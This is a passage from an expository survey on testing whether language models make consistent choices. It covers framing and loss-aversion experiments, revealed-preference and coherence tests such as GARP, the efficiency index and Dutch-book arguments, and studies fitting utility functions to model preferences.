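An experiment on wording tests reference independence only if both versions lead to the same outcomes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs Kahneman and Tversky's two problems, in dollars, in a single prompt with an instruction to treat them as separate. They collected 100 responses from each model. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both problems. If outcomes are final positions, the first three models clearly violated reference independence.

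However, the answer key is stricter than the theory. Bini and colleagues classify a response as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times, and put gambling both times under "other". A model that gambles both times also treats the same final positions alike, so it is just as consistent. A risk-neutral agent could make either pair of choices, since every option leaves it with 1,500 on average.

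These models date from 2023 and 2024. Within each family, the larger or newer ones tended to answer questions about preferences more like people. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility reduced human-like answers to those questions by only three or four percentage points. Giving it a detailed procedure for applying expected utility didn't help.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. In one scenario, a disease threatens 600 people. The safe option saves 200 of them, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Another version states the same facts in terms of deaths. Three other scenarios, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, also came in both wordings. Seven cards held further information about the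 options, and a model could open up to a set number of them before choosing.

| Model | No cards: safe choices, gain / loss wording | Up to 4 cards: safe choices, gain / loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 100% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 100% / 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 100% / 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 98% / 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 99% / 68% |
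| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 100% / 34% |

Without cards, loss wording reduced safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points. A difference in meaning between the two versions probably doesn't explain gaps this large, although the versions would differ slightly if a reader took "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200.

The improvement with cards is harder to interpret. Most cards listed drawbacks of the risky option, such as side effects or a later start. Four of the six models already chose the safe option at least 97% of the time under gain wording, so the cards could hardly raise that share. They could still raise the share under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. With cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option more often under both wordings, and its gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none.

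*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies advice instead of gambles. Its benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, has 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, someone is considering an important step, such as a treatment or an investment. The gain version gives the chance of success, such as "80% chance of success", and the loss version gives the same odds as "20% chance of not succeeding". There is also a neutral version, and each version is written at four levels of probability, which makes 2,880 prompts. The model advises yes or no, or answers "uncertain".

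Across seven LLMs, the advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% were direct reversals between yes and no. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. The rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

An agent close to indifference could waver between "yes" and "uncertain" without a stable bias. To check how much of the effect came from wavering, Zhang and colleagues repeated prompts for three of the models. Answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, compared with 34.3% for answers to different versions, so chance variation explains only a small part of the effect.

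They also tried two remedies on the same three models. Stating the chances of both success and failure reduced changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which identical prompts produced different answers. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced changes only to 22.8%. A developer who wants consistent advice could therefore add the missing probability to the prompt. This makes the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, since a model can give the same bad advice under both wordings.

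### When two wordings are not the same choice

One experiment seems to show that framing has little effect on models trained to reason before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 LLMs and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each in a gain and a loss version. They found that reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to it.

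The two versions in this experiment lead to different outcomes, though. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. Neither version includes an initial gift that would make the final positions equal. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent when it makes opposite choices in the two versions, as a risk-neutral agent would. Such an agent takes the gamble for gains, which is worth $4,000 on average, and the certain loss.

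Other expected-utility agents can fail this measure. For example, an agent with $10,000 and the utility function from STEER-ME with γ = 3 takes both the certain gain and the certain loss. Its choices maximize a single utility function for final wealth, but it gets the lowest consistency score on this pair. Someone who takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss gets the highest score, even though this is the human pattern that framing tests usually look for. This scoring may help explain why the people in the experiment seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

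The experiment shows that the reasoning models stayed close to risk neutrality for both gains and losses, but not that they ignore wording when the outcomes are the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the insensitive models here, changed its advice with the wording in 32.6% of cases in FrameBench-HPS. One possible reason is that Ge and colleagues' questions provide everything needed to calculate an average payoff, while questions about a treatment or a career don't specify how good or bad each result would be.

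*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) asked 82 LLMs to imagine a vote by all of humanity. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B. One version of the prompt describes the vote from a single voter's point of view. The other describes what happens to each group and adds that everyone survives if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

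Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent, but the second leaves out what happens in an exact tie. A larger problem is that the right choice for someone who cares about other people depends on how they expect others to vote. A prompt that highlights how everyone can survive may raise a model's estimate of how many others will vote for B. That wouldn't justify a different choice by a model that cares only about its own survival, since A is always safe. So the experiment shows that wording has a large effect, but some models may have changed their estimates of the vote rather than violated reference independence.

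The subject matter can also change the choice. Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested prospect theory on five LLMs and found that their appetite for risk depended on the scenario's subject matter as well as on whether it described gains or losses. An agent that gambles with money but not with lives may simply have different utilities for the two. A test of framing therefore has to keep the subject matter the same in both versions.

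### Loss aversion and the endowment effect in language models

Tak and colleagues measured loss aversion by offering LLMs coin tosses with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14. Whole-dollar amounts give 100 bets. Leaving aside ties, an agent that maximizes expected value accepts the 45 bets in which the gain exceeds the loss, while one that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains accepts only six. This design can easily distinguish the two agents, unlike STEER's card games, where both give the same answer.

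When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they showed little sign of loss aversion, weighting a dollar lost about as much as a dollar gained. Several models that answered without reasoning were more likely to accept a bet when the possible loss was larger, which makes no sense as a preference. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused every bet. An agent's apparent attitude to losses can therefore come from its instructions, so a tester has to know those instructions before attributing the attitude to the model.

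To test for the endowment effect, Tak and colleagues asked models for buying and selling prices for everyday items such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella. People usually ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, but every model in the experiment gave higher buying prices than selling prices. Qwen3-4B's average buying price was $7.89, and its average selling price was $5.17.

This reversed gap is harder to defend than the human one. If an agent ranks final positions and prefers more money to less, then after buying a mug for $7 it can't be willing to sell it for $6, whatever the shape of its utility function. It would have regarded both trades as improvements, yet end up with no mug and $1 less than it started with. A high selling price doesn't lead to this kind of loss, because the agent keeps what it has. If Qwen3-4B acted on its stated prices, a trader could repeatedly sell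 it a mug and buy it back at a profit.

The model might not have treated the prices as offers it would act on. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of looking after their own interests. They also tried two other descriptions of the sale. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The owner had also just been given the item in the original prompt, but the average price there was $5.17.

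## How can consistency be tested without an answer key?

A coherence test checks whether an agent's choices fit together, whatever its goals are, so it needs only the agent's own answers. For example, Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's buying prices for everyday items were higher than its selling prices, which is inconsistent no matter what the items are worth.

Consistency tests suit cases where nobody can write a credible answer key. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), LLMs decided which insurance claims to send for investigation. No list of correct choices existed, and making one would have meant consulting experts, whose judgments vary. Scoring the decisions by their results would not have helped much, because results also depend on luck. Insuring a house, for example, isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down.

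Coherence tests also suit cases where the right choice depends on the agent's own goals, as it does with the two home insurance plans.

### Theorems that work in both directions

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes building coherence tests from representation theorems, such as the vNM theorem. Under such a theorem, an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if some objective explains them. The objective can be a utility function, a set of probabilities, or both.

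The "if" half means that every agent with such an objective passes the test. The "only if" half is more useful to a tester. If the choices satisfy all the conditions, some objective explains them, so no further test of the same choices could show that the agent is irrational by that standard. A benchmark that checks for a list of biases doesn't guarantee this, since an agent could avoid every listed bias and still be inconsistent in some other way.

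The vNM theorem is awkward to use as a test because it concerns preferences over all possible lotteries, and a tester sees only some of them. No finite list of choices can violate the continuity axiom, for example. Andrews therefore relies on theorems about finite data, and describes one test for beliefs, one for purchases, and one for beliefs and preferences together. In each test, a program generates the choice problems, the model answers them, and a formula turns the answers into a measure of inconsistency, so no person has to label anything. Andrews suggests that developers could also use these measures as penalties when training a model.

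### Beliefs and sure losses

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. We can treat each probability as the price at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader sells the agent one ticket of each kind.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| No-rain ticket, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
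| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If its two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the trader could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets from it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that stated probabilities avoid every sure loss of this kind exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

With more events, the inconsistency can be harder to spot. Suppose the agent gives rain in Boston a probability of 0.5, rain in New York 0.4, rain in both cities 0.3, and rain in at least one of them 0.7. Any two of these numbers look consistent with each other. But the probabilities for "both" and "at least one" add up to 1.0, while those for the two cities add up to 0.9, and the two totals should be equal. A trader can sell the agent tickets on "both" and "at least one" for $1.00 and buy tickets on the two cities from it for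 $0.90. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent again loses 10 cents.

Andrews measures incoherence by the largest sure loss a trader could impose per dollar of tickets, counting each ticket by what it can pay out. This is 5 cents in the first example, where the trader needs two $1 tickets to make 10 cents, and 2.5 cents in the second. Linear programming can find the trader's best trades, even for a long list of events. The measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. In the first example, lowering both probabilities by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, is enough.

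### Purchases and the efficiency index

An agent that buys one bundle of goods passes up the others it could afford, so its purchases are evidence of its preferences. If it buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, then x is "directly revealed preferred" to y. These comparisons can form chains, so if y is also directly revealed preferred to z, then x is "revealed preferred" to z.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of choices, the agent never buys y when x would have cost less. The following two purchases violate GARP.

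| Price of rice | Price of beans | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 rice, 4 beans | $10 | $8 |
| $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 2 beans | $10 | $8 |

When rice was cheap, the agent bought the bundle with more beans, although it could have bought the bundle with more rice and had $2 left for extra food. If more food is better, it must strictly prefer the bundle with more beans. But when beans were cheap, it bought the bundle with more rice, although it could have bought the other bundle and again had money left for extra food. No utility function that increases with food can explain both choices.

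The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them. (A concave function never bends upwards, so a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.) The requirement that utility increases matters because an agent that was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting itself. Requiring concavity does not make the test stricter, because if any utility function explains the purchases and always leaves some slightly different bundle that the agent would prefer, a concave one explains them too.

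Chains of purchases matter because an agent can be consistent in every pair of purchases and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it has $2 to spend each day and buys one drink.

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Tea |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Coffee |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Juice |

An agent chose tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday, and juice over tea on Wednesday. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the third drink was too expensive each day, but all three together violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

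GARP is either satisfied or violated, so researchers usually also report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how serious the violations are. For a given number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times what the agent spent on x. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the largest e at which no violations remain, so an agent that never violates GARP has an index of 1. In the rice and beans example, the agent spent $10 each time, and the other bundle cost $8. At e = 0.9 the limit is $9, so both comparisons still count and they conflict. At e = 0.8 the limit is exactly $8, so neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the limit, the conflict disappears, and the index is 0.8.

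One way to interpret an index of 0.8 is that some utility function ranks each bundle the agent bought at least as high as any bundle that would have cost 20% less. The agent may be wasting up to a fifth of its budget.

The index has a technical flaw, which Andrews shows how to avoid. Suppose rice and beans each cost $1 a unit, and the agent buys 1 unit of rice and 3 of beans, although 3 of rice and 1 of beans would also have cost $4. Later, rice costs $2 and beans $1, and the agent spends $7 on 3 units of rice and 1 of beans, when its earlier bundle would have cost $5. This violates GARP, but the index still comes out as 1, because the first comparison holds only when the two bundles cost exactly the same and so disappears as soon as e falls below 1. Exact ties of this kind have zero probability if the tester draws the prices independently from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole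 budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and budget for that choice.

### Beliefs and preferences together

An agent might have coherent beliefs and satisfy GARP without using its beliefs when it chooses, because GARP is a condition for having a utility function over bundles, and that function doesn't have to be an expected utility. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that covers both coherent beliefs and GARP for agents that divide a budget between bets.

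Suppose a rain claim pays $10 if it rains and a dry claim pays $10 if it doesn't. The agent makes two purchases.

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Bought | Payout if it rains | Payout if it's dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $3 | 3 rain, 2 dry | $30 | $20 |
| $5 | $5 | 5 rain, 10 dry | $50 | $100 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. At the first prices, the agent spent $24 and its later bundle would have cost $60, so its first choice does not reveal a preference for the first bundle over the later one.

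The two purchases don't fit subjective expected utility (SEU) if the agent is cautious or risk-neutral, meaning that it never values an extra dollar more when it has more money. At the first prices, rain claims cost twice as much as dry ones, but the agent still chose to have more money if it rained. That makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. At equal prices, it chose to have more money if it was dry, so it must think rain is no more likely than dry weather. No single probability of rain meets both conditions.

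Echenique and Saito's condition extends this argument to any number of states and purchases. The tester lists pairs of payouts, each with a larger and a smaller one. Every state must appear as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones, and so must every purchase. This balance cancels out the agent's unknown probabilities and the size of its budgets. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the claim with the larger payout by the price of the claim with the smaller one. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Here the pairs are $30 and $20 from the first purchase and $100 and $50 from the second, and the product is 6/3 × 5/5 = 2, which violates the condition.

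Purchases satisfy this condition for every such list exactly when some set of positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function for money explain them as maximizing SEU. Andrews also adapts the efficiency index to this condition by counting a pair only if the smaller payout is less than e times the larger. The example then scores 2/3, because the pair of $30 and $20 stops counting once e falls to 2/3.

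An agent that fails this test violates SEU, but it may still have good reasons for its choices. Someone with a leaky roof might badly need the first $30 or so when it rains, but have no special need for money when it's dry. A utility function that depends on the weather can explain both purchases, and Echenique and Saito have a separate version of their condition for such agents. Andrews found no published work that applied this kind of test to language models.

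### What a pass does and doesn't establish

Passing one of these tests shows that at least one objective explains the observed choices, but usually many do. An agent that bought one bundle at one set of prices could have almost any utility function, and even a long list of purchases fits more than one.

A pass doesn't establish that the objective is a good one. As Andrews puts it, the probabilities and the utility function "could be terrible".

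Passing also doesn't show that the agent reasoned its way to its choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies GARP to a worm about a millimetre long and finds that the worm chooses its food as if it were maximizing utility. This kind of consistency, which the paper calls technical rationality, doesn't require reasoning. A fixed habit can also be enough, since an agent that always spends half of its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices.

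With LLMs, the tester also has to decide whose choices to test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests of LLMs often treat the prompt as a kind of budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. A model that answers as a cautious pensioner in one prompt and as a venture capitalist in another may look inconsistent when it is just following instructions. Andrews recommends giving the model one role per batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. However, different wordings of the same problem should go into the same batch, so that a model fails if its choices change with the wording.

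### Choices that vary from one answer to the next

The tests so far treat each choice as definite, but an LLM asked the same question twice may give two different answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes an LLM's choice as a distribution over the alternatives. Variation alone doesn't show that an agent is irrational, but it means the tester needs a rule for deciding when the agent counts as preferring one option.

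Let P(x, y) be the probability that the agent picks x over y. The weakest rule counts x as preferred whenever P(x, y) is at least 1/2, and requires these preferences to be transitive. This is weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how large the probabilities can be. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines it, if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then

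P(x, z) ≥ max{P(x, y), P(y, z)}.

Suppose an agent picks tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over juice 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick tea over juice at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 70%, and the strong version at least 80%.

The strong condition makes sense if the agent has a single ranking but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose each drink has a fixed score, and the same kind of random noise disturbs every score whenever the agent compares two drinks. The gap between the scores for tea and juice is the sum of the other two gaps, so the agent should confuse tea and juice least often. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that all models of this type satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In one common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 give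 28 to 3, so the agent should pick tea over juice about 90% of the time.

An agent could also vary because it has several rankings and draws on a different one each time. Each ranking might be perfectly transitive, but the overall pattern need not be. Suppose the agent uses each of these rankings a third of the time, from best to worst:

- tea, coffee, juice
- coffee, juice, tea
- juice, tea, coffee

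Tea beats coffee in two of the three rankings, coffee beats juice in two, and juice beats tea in two. The agent therefore picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each with probability 2/3. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity, although the agent never uses a circular ranking. Three people taking turns answering could produce the same pattern.

In any transitive ranking, at most two of the statements "tea beats coffee", "coffee beats juice" and "juice beats tea" are true. If an agent only switches between transitive rankings, the probabilities of those three choices therefore can't add up to more than 2. An agent that made each choice 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, so switching between rankings couldn't explain its choices. By measuring these probabilities, a tester can distinguish, at least in clear cases, between an agent that sometimes errs,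 one that switches between rankings, and one whose preferences really are circular.

### A scale from random choice to strict maximization

Helzner builds noise into the standard itself. The model assumes that the agent has beliefs and utilities, which give each option r an expected utility V(r), and that it picks r with probability

exp(αV(r)) / Σ exp(αV(j)),

where the sum covers all the options on the menu. Helzner calls α the agent's sensitivity to SEU maximization. If α is 0, the agent picks at random. As α increases, the agent picks the best option more and more often, and in the limit it always does.

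If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent with α = 0 picks the better one half the time, one with α = 10 picks it 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 picks it 99% of the time. Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling α, so Helzner fixes the scale by setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

The tester has to estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities from the same choices used to estimate α. In Helzner's simulations, choices between uncertain options were enough to estimate α fairly well but gave only vague estimates of the beliefs and utilities. Choices depend on expected utility, which multiplies probabilities by utilities. If an agent thinks a repair has an 80% chance of partly working, and gives that outcome a utility of 0.5, the outcome adds 0.4 to the repair's expected utility. A probability of 50% and a utility of 0.8 would add the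 same amount. Other choices might distinguish these two cases, but it can take a lot of them. Savage's theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that we know the agent's preferences among all possible bets.

Choices between lotteries with known probabilities depend on an agent's utilities but not on its beliefs, so with enough varied lotteries a tester could in theory work out the utilities exactly. But when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 uncertain choices with choices between known lotteries, the range of plausible utilities narrowed by less than 1%. Doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%. These results are encouraging for a tester who only wants to know how closely an agent follows SEU, but less so for anyone who hopes to infer an AI agent's values from its choices.

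Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the insurance claims and a set of gambles on urns, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random an LLM's output is. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose in both tasks. For the urns, its estimated sensitivity was about 110 at temperature 0 and 52 at temperature 1.5. If one gamble's expected utility is 0.02 higher than another's, these estimates imply that GPT-4o picks it about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% at temperature 1.5.

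Claude's estimates went up and down with no clear trend as temperature rose, but the insurance experiment could have missed an effect. It could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall in that task was about 25.

A value of α means little outside the model that produced it. A low value could come from a careless agent, or from a careful one that maximizes something other than expected utility. An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities could get a high value, because the model might represent its caution as pessimistic beliefs. Helzner therefore compares values only within the same experiment and doesn't rank the two LLMs by rationality.

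### How easy is the test to pass?

A high consistency score is informative only if an inconsistent agent would probably have scored lower. Statisticians call a test's ability to detect a real fault its power.

A test with only two purchases has very little power. In the example with rice and beans, an agent that picked a point at random along each budget line would violate GARP only if it bought fewer than 3⅓ units of rice when rice was cheaper and fewer than 3⅓ units of beans when beans were cheaper. Each has a probability of one third, so the agent would pass 8 times out of 9. If the prices were $1 and $10 instead of $1 and $2, it would pass more than 99% of the time. A violation is possible only if the budget lines cross, which they never do when prices are the same, because the larger budget contains everything in the smaller one.

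In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods. Each test used 25 budgets with different prices, which gives 300 pairs of budgets to compare. Depending on the test, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the decision-maker and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each test 100 times and gave the same tasks to people from a representative US sample. They also tested the model with prices stated as points per unit instead of units per point, and with a choice of 11 options along the budget line. The table shows the average efficiency index.

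| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain had no GARP violations. To check the test's power, Chen and colleagues simulated agents that picked points at random along the same kinds of budget lines, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, a summary for general readers, Chen and Liu (2025) say this comparison confirms that the test is powerful enough.

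Chen and colleagues' figures imply that random choosers averaged about 0.72 on the index, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. After the rewording, GPT-3.5 scored 0.698 for sharing money with a stranger, which was no better than random. People's scores also fell in the two variations, but by less than GPT-3.5's.

Doing better than random choosers is an easy test to pass, though. Chen and colleagues also built artificial agents by mixing choices from different people or from different runs of GPT-3.5. At least 95% of the agents built from people's choices violated GARP, compared with only 8% to 26% of those built from GPT-3.5's. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the low rate to the similarity of the model's preferences from run to run. But the low rate also means that these budgets would rarely expose an agent that mixed several versions of GPT-3.5's behaviour.

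Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function in each domain, and the estimates were all close to √A + √B, where A and B are the amounts of the two goods. An agent maximizes that function by dividing its points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys $0.80 of one and $0.20 of the other, the agent assigns them 80 and 20 points. GPT-3.5 gave this answer when a practice question asked it to share money with a stranger at those rates. The model may therefore have applied the same arithmetic rule in all four domains. An agent that follows this rule gets a perfect consistency index. The rule would also fit the results in the reworded version, where finding the right proportions takes an extra step. Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording pushed the model towards common phrases such as a "50-50 split".

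Using only two goods also limits the test. With two goods, whenever purchases form a circle, two of those purchases conflict directly, so the test can't detect an agent like the one that went from tea to coffee to juice. Andrews suggests that GARP would be more demanding with more goods and more budgets, which is practical for LLMs because they can answer far more questions than people can.

Random choices can also be used to set a pass mark. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to choose from a limited set of combined answers, much as a shopper chooses from a budget. Seror generated 1,000 sets of random choices for each model and passed the model if it was more consistent than 95% of them. Seven models passed,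 while about two would have passed by luck if all 39 had chosen at random. This suggests some real consistency, although the models that passed still violated GARP.

A harder test would tailor its budgets to the agent. Andrews proposes having a second model write new problems based on the agent's earlier performance. For an agent like GPT-3.5, the second model could set prices so that the budget lines cross close to the bundles the agent usually buys, where even a small inconsistency would produce a violation.

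## How consistent are language models' choices?

LLMs usually choose roughly as if they ranked outcomes on a single scale. But they depart from that ranking when the options are similar, when the order of the options is swapped, or when researchers measure the same preference in a different way. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how coherent the models are, partly because they count different kinds of failure.

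### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences comes from a large study by Mazeika and colleagues, which included their experiment on delayed rewards. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders. They tested 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and five proprietary ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest, so the results describe models from 2024 and earlier.

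Because a model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome x fluctuates around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and variances of 0.5 each, a model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities from some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

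The predictions were more accurate for larger and more capable models. These models were also more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a circle (x over y, y over z, and z over x) fell below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of lotteries with those of their outcomes. The distances between utilities come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, not from choices between lotteries, so a lottery's utility need not match the average for its outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The more capable models came closer to this average, both when they were given the odds and when they had to judge the odds themselves. In one case of the second kind, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential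 election should be an average over the possible candidates.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. If it wavers, it could be indifferent or it could have a preferential gap. The experiment didn't test whether adding a small bonus to one option would settle the choice, which would help tell the two apart.

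The models' choices also depended on the order of the options, which complicates the fit. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders gives each outcome a 50% chance in such cases, which the fitted model treats as near-indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this interpretation is correct, because the utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging.

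### Improving one option step by step

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still predict new ones poorly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. Each outcome and its versions formed a ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a deep recession to a mild one. People reviewed the ladders and flagged 35 for revision. In the final audit, GPT-5.5 checked whether each step in 146 ladders was a real improvement, and 100 ladders passed.

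Each tested model compared every rung of each ladder with the same 30 statements from outside that ladder, 20 times per pair. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven rungs over one statement. If a mild recession is better than a deep one, an agent should choose the mild one over any third outcome at least as often as it chooses the deep one, so the curve should never fall as the rungs get better.

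Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves never fell. One configuration, a version of GLM-4.5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) without any training as an assistant, scored 10.1%, and the other 15 averaged 62.8%. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which rung was better.

The curves had a statistically significant trend in 77.2% of cases. Position on the ladder also helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. When their regression compared a case in which a model chose the rung with one in which it didn't, it gave the higher probability to the case in which the model chose the rung 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the rungs.

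The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. Newer and stronger models have since come out.

| Model | Curves that never fall: without / with reasoning | Curves with a clear trend: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% / 80.1% | 63.5% / 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% / 70.7% | 79.1% / 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% / 74.0% | 89.6% / 74.3% |
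| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% / 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than model size. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, did better with reasoning than the full GPT-5.4 did without it, and GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. But the large gains from reasoning all came from one family of models. The gains were small for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

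Another weakness of the pass rate is that a flat curve passes. If the outside statement describes a catastrophe, a model may pick every rung over it, and the curve stays at 100% whether or not the model prefers some rungs to others. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but at least 22% of its curves passed without a clear trend. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from making answers all-or-nothing, which leaves fewer places for a curve to dip.

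Scores varied by subject too. With reasoning, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data on contested subjects. The evidence for this is weak because there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom, and one about religion.

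### How both findings can hold

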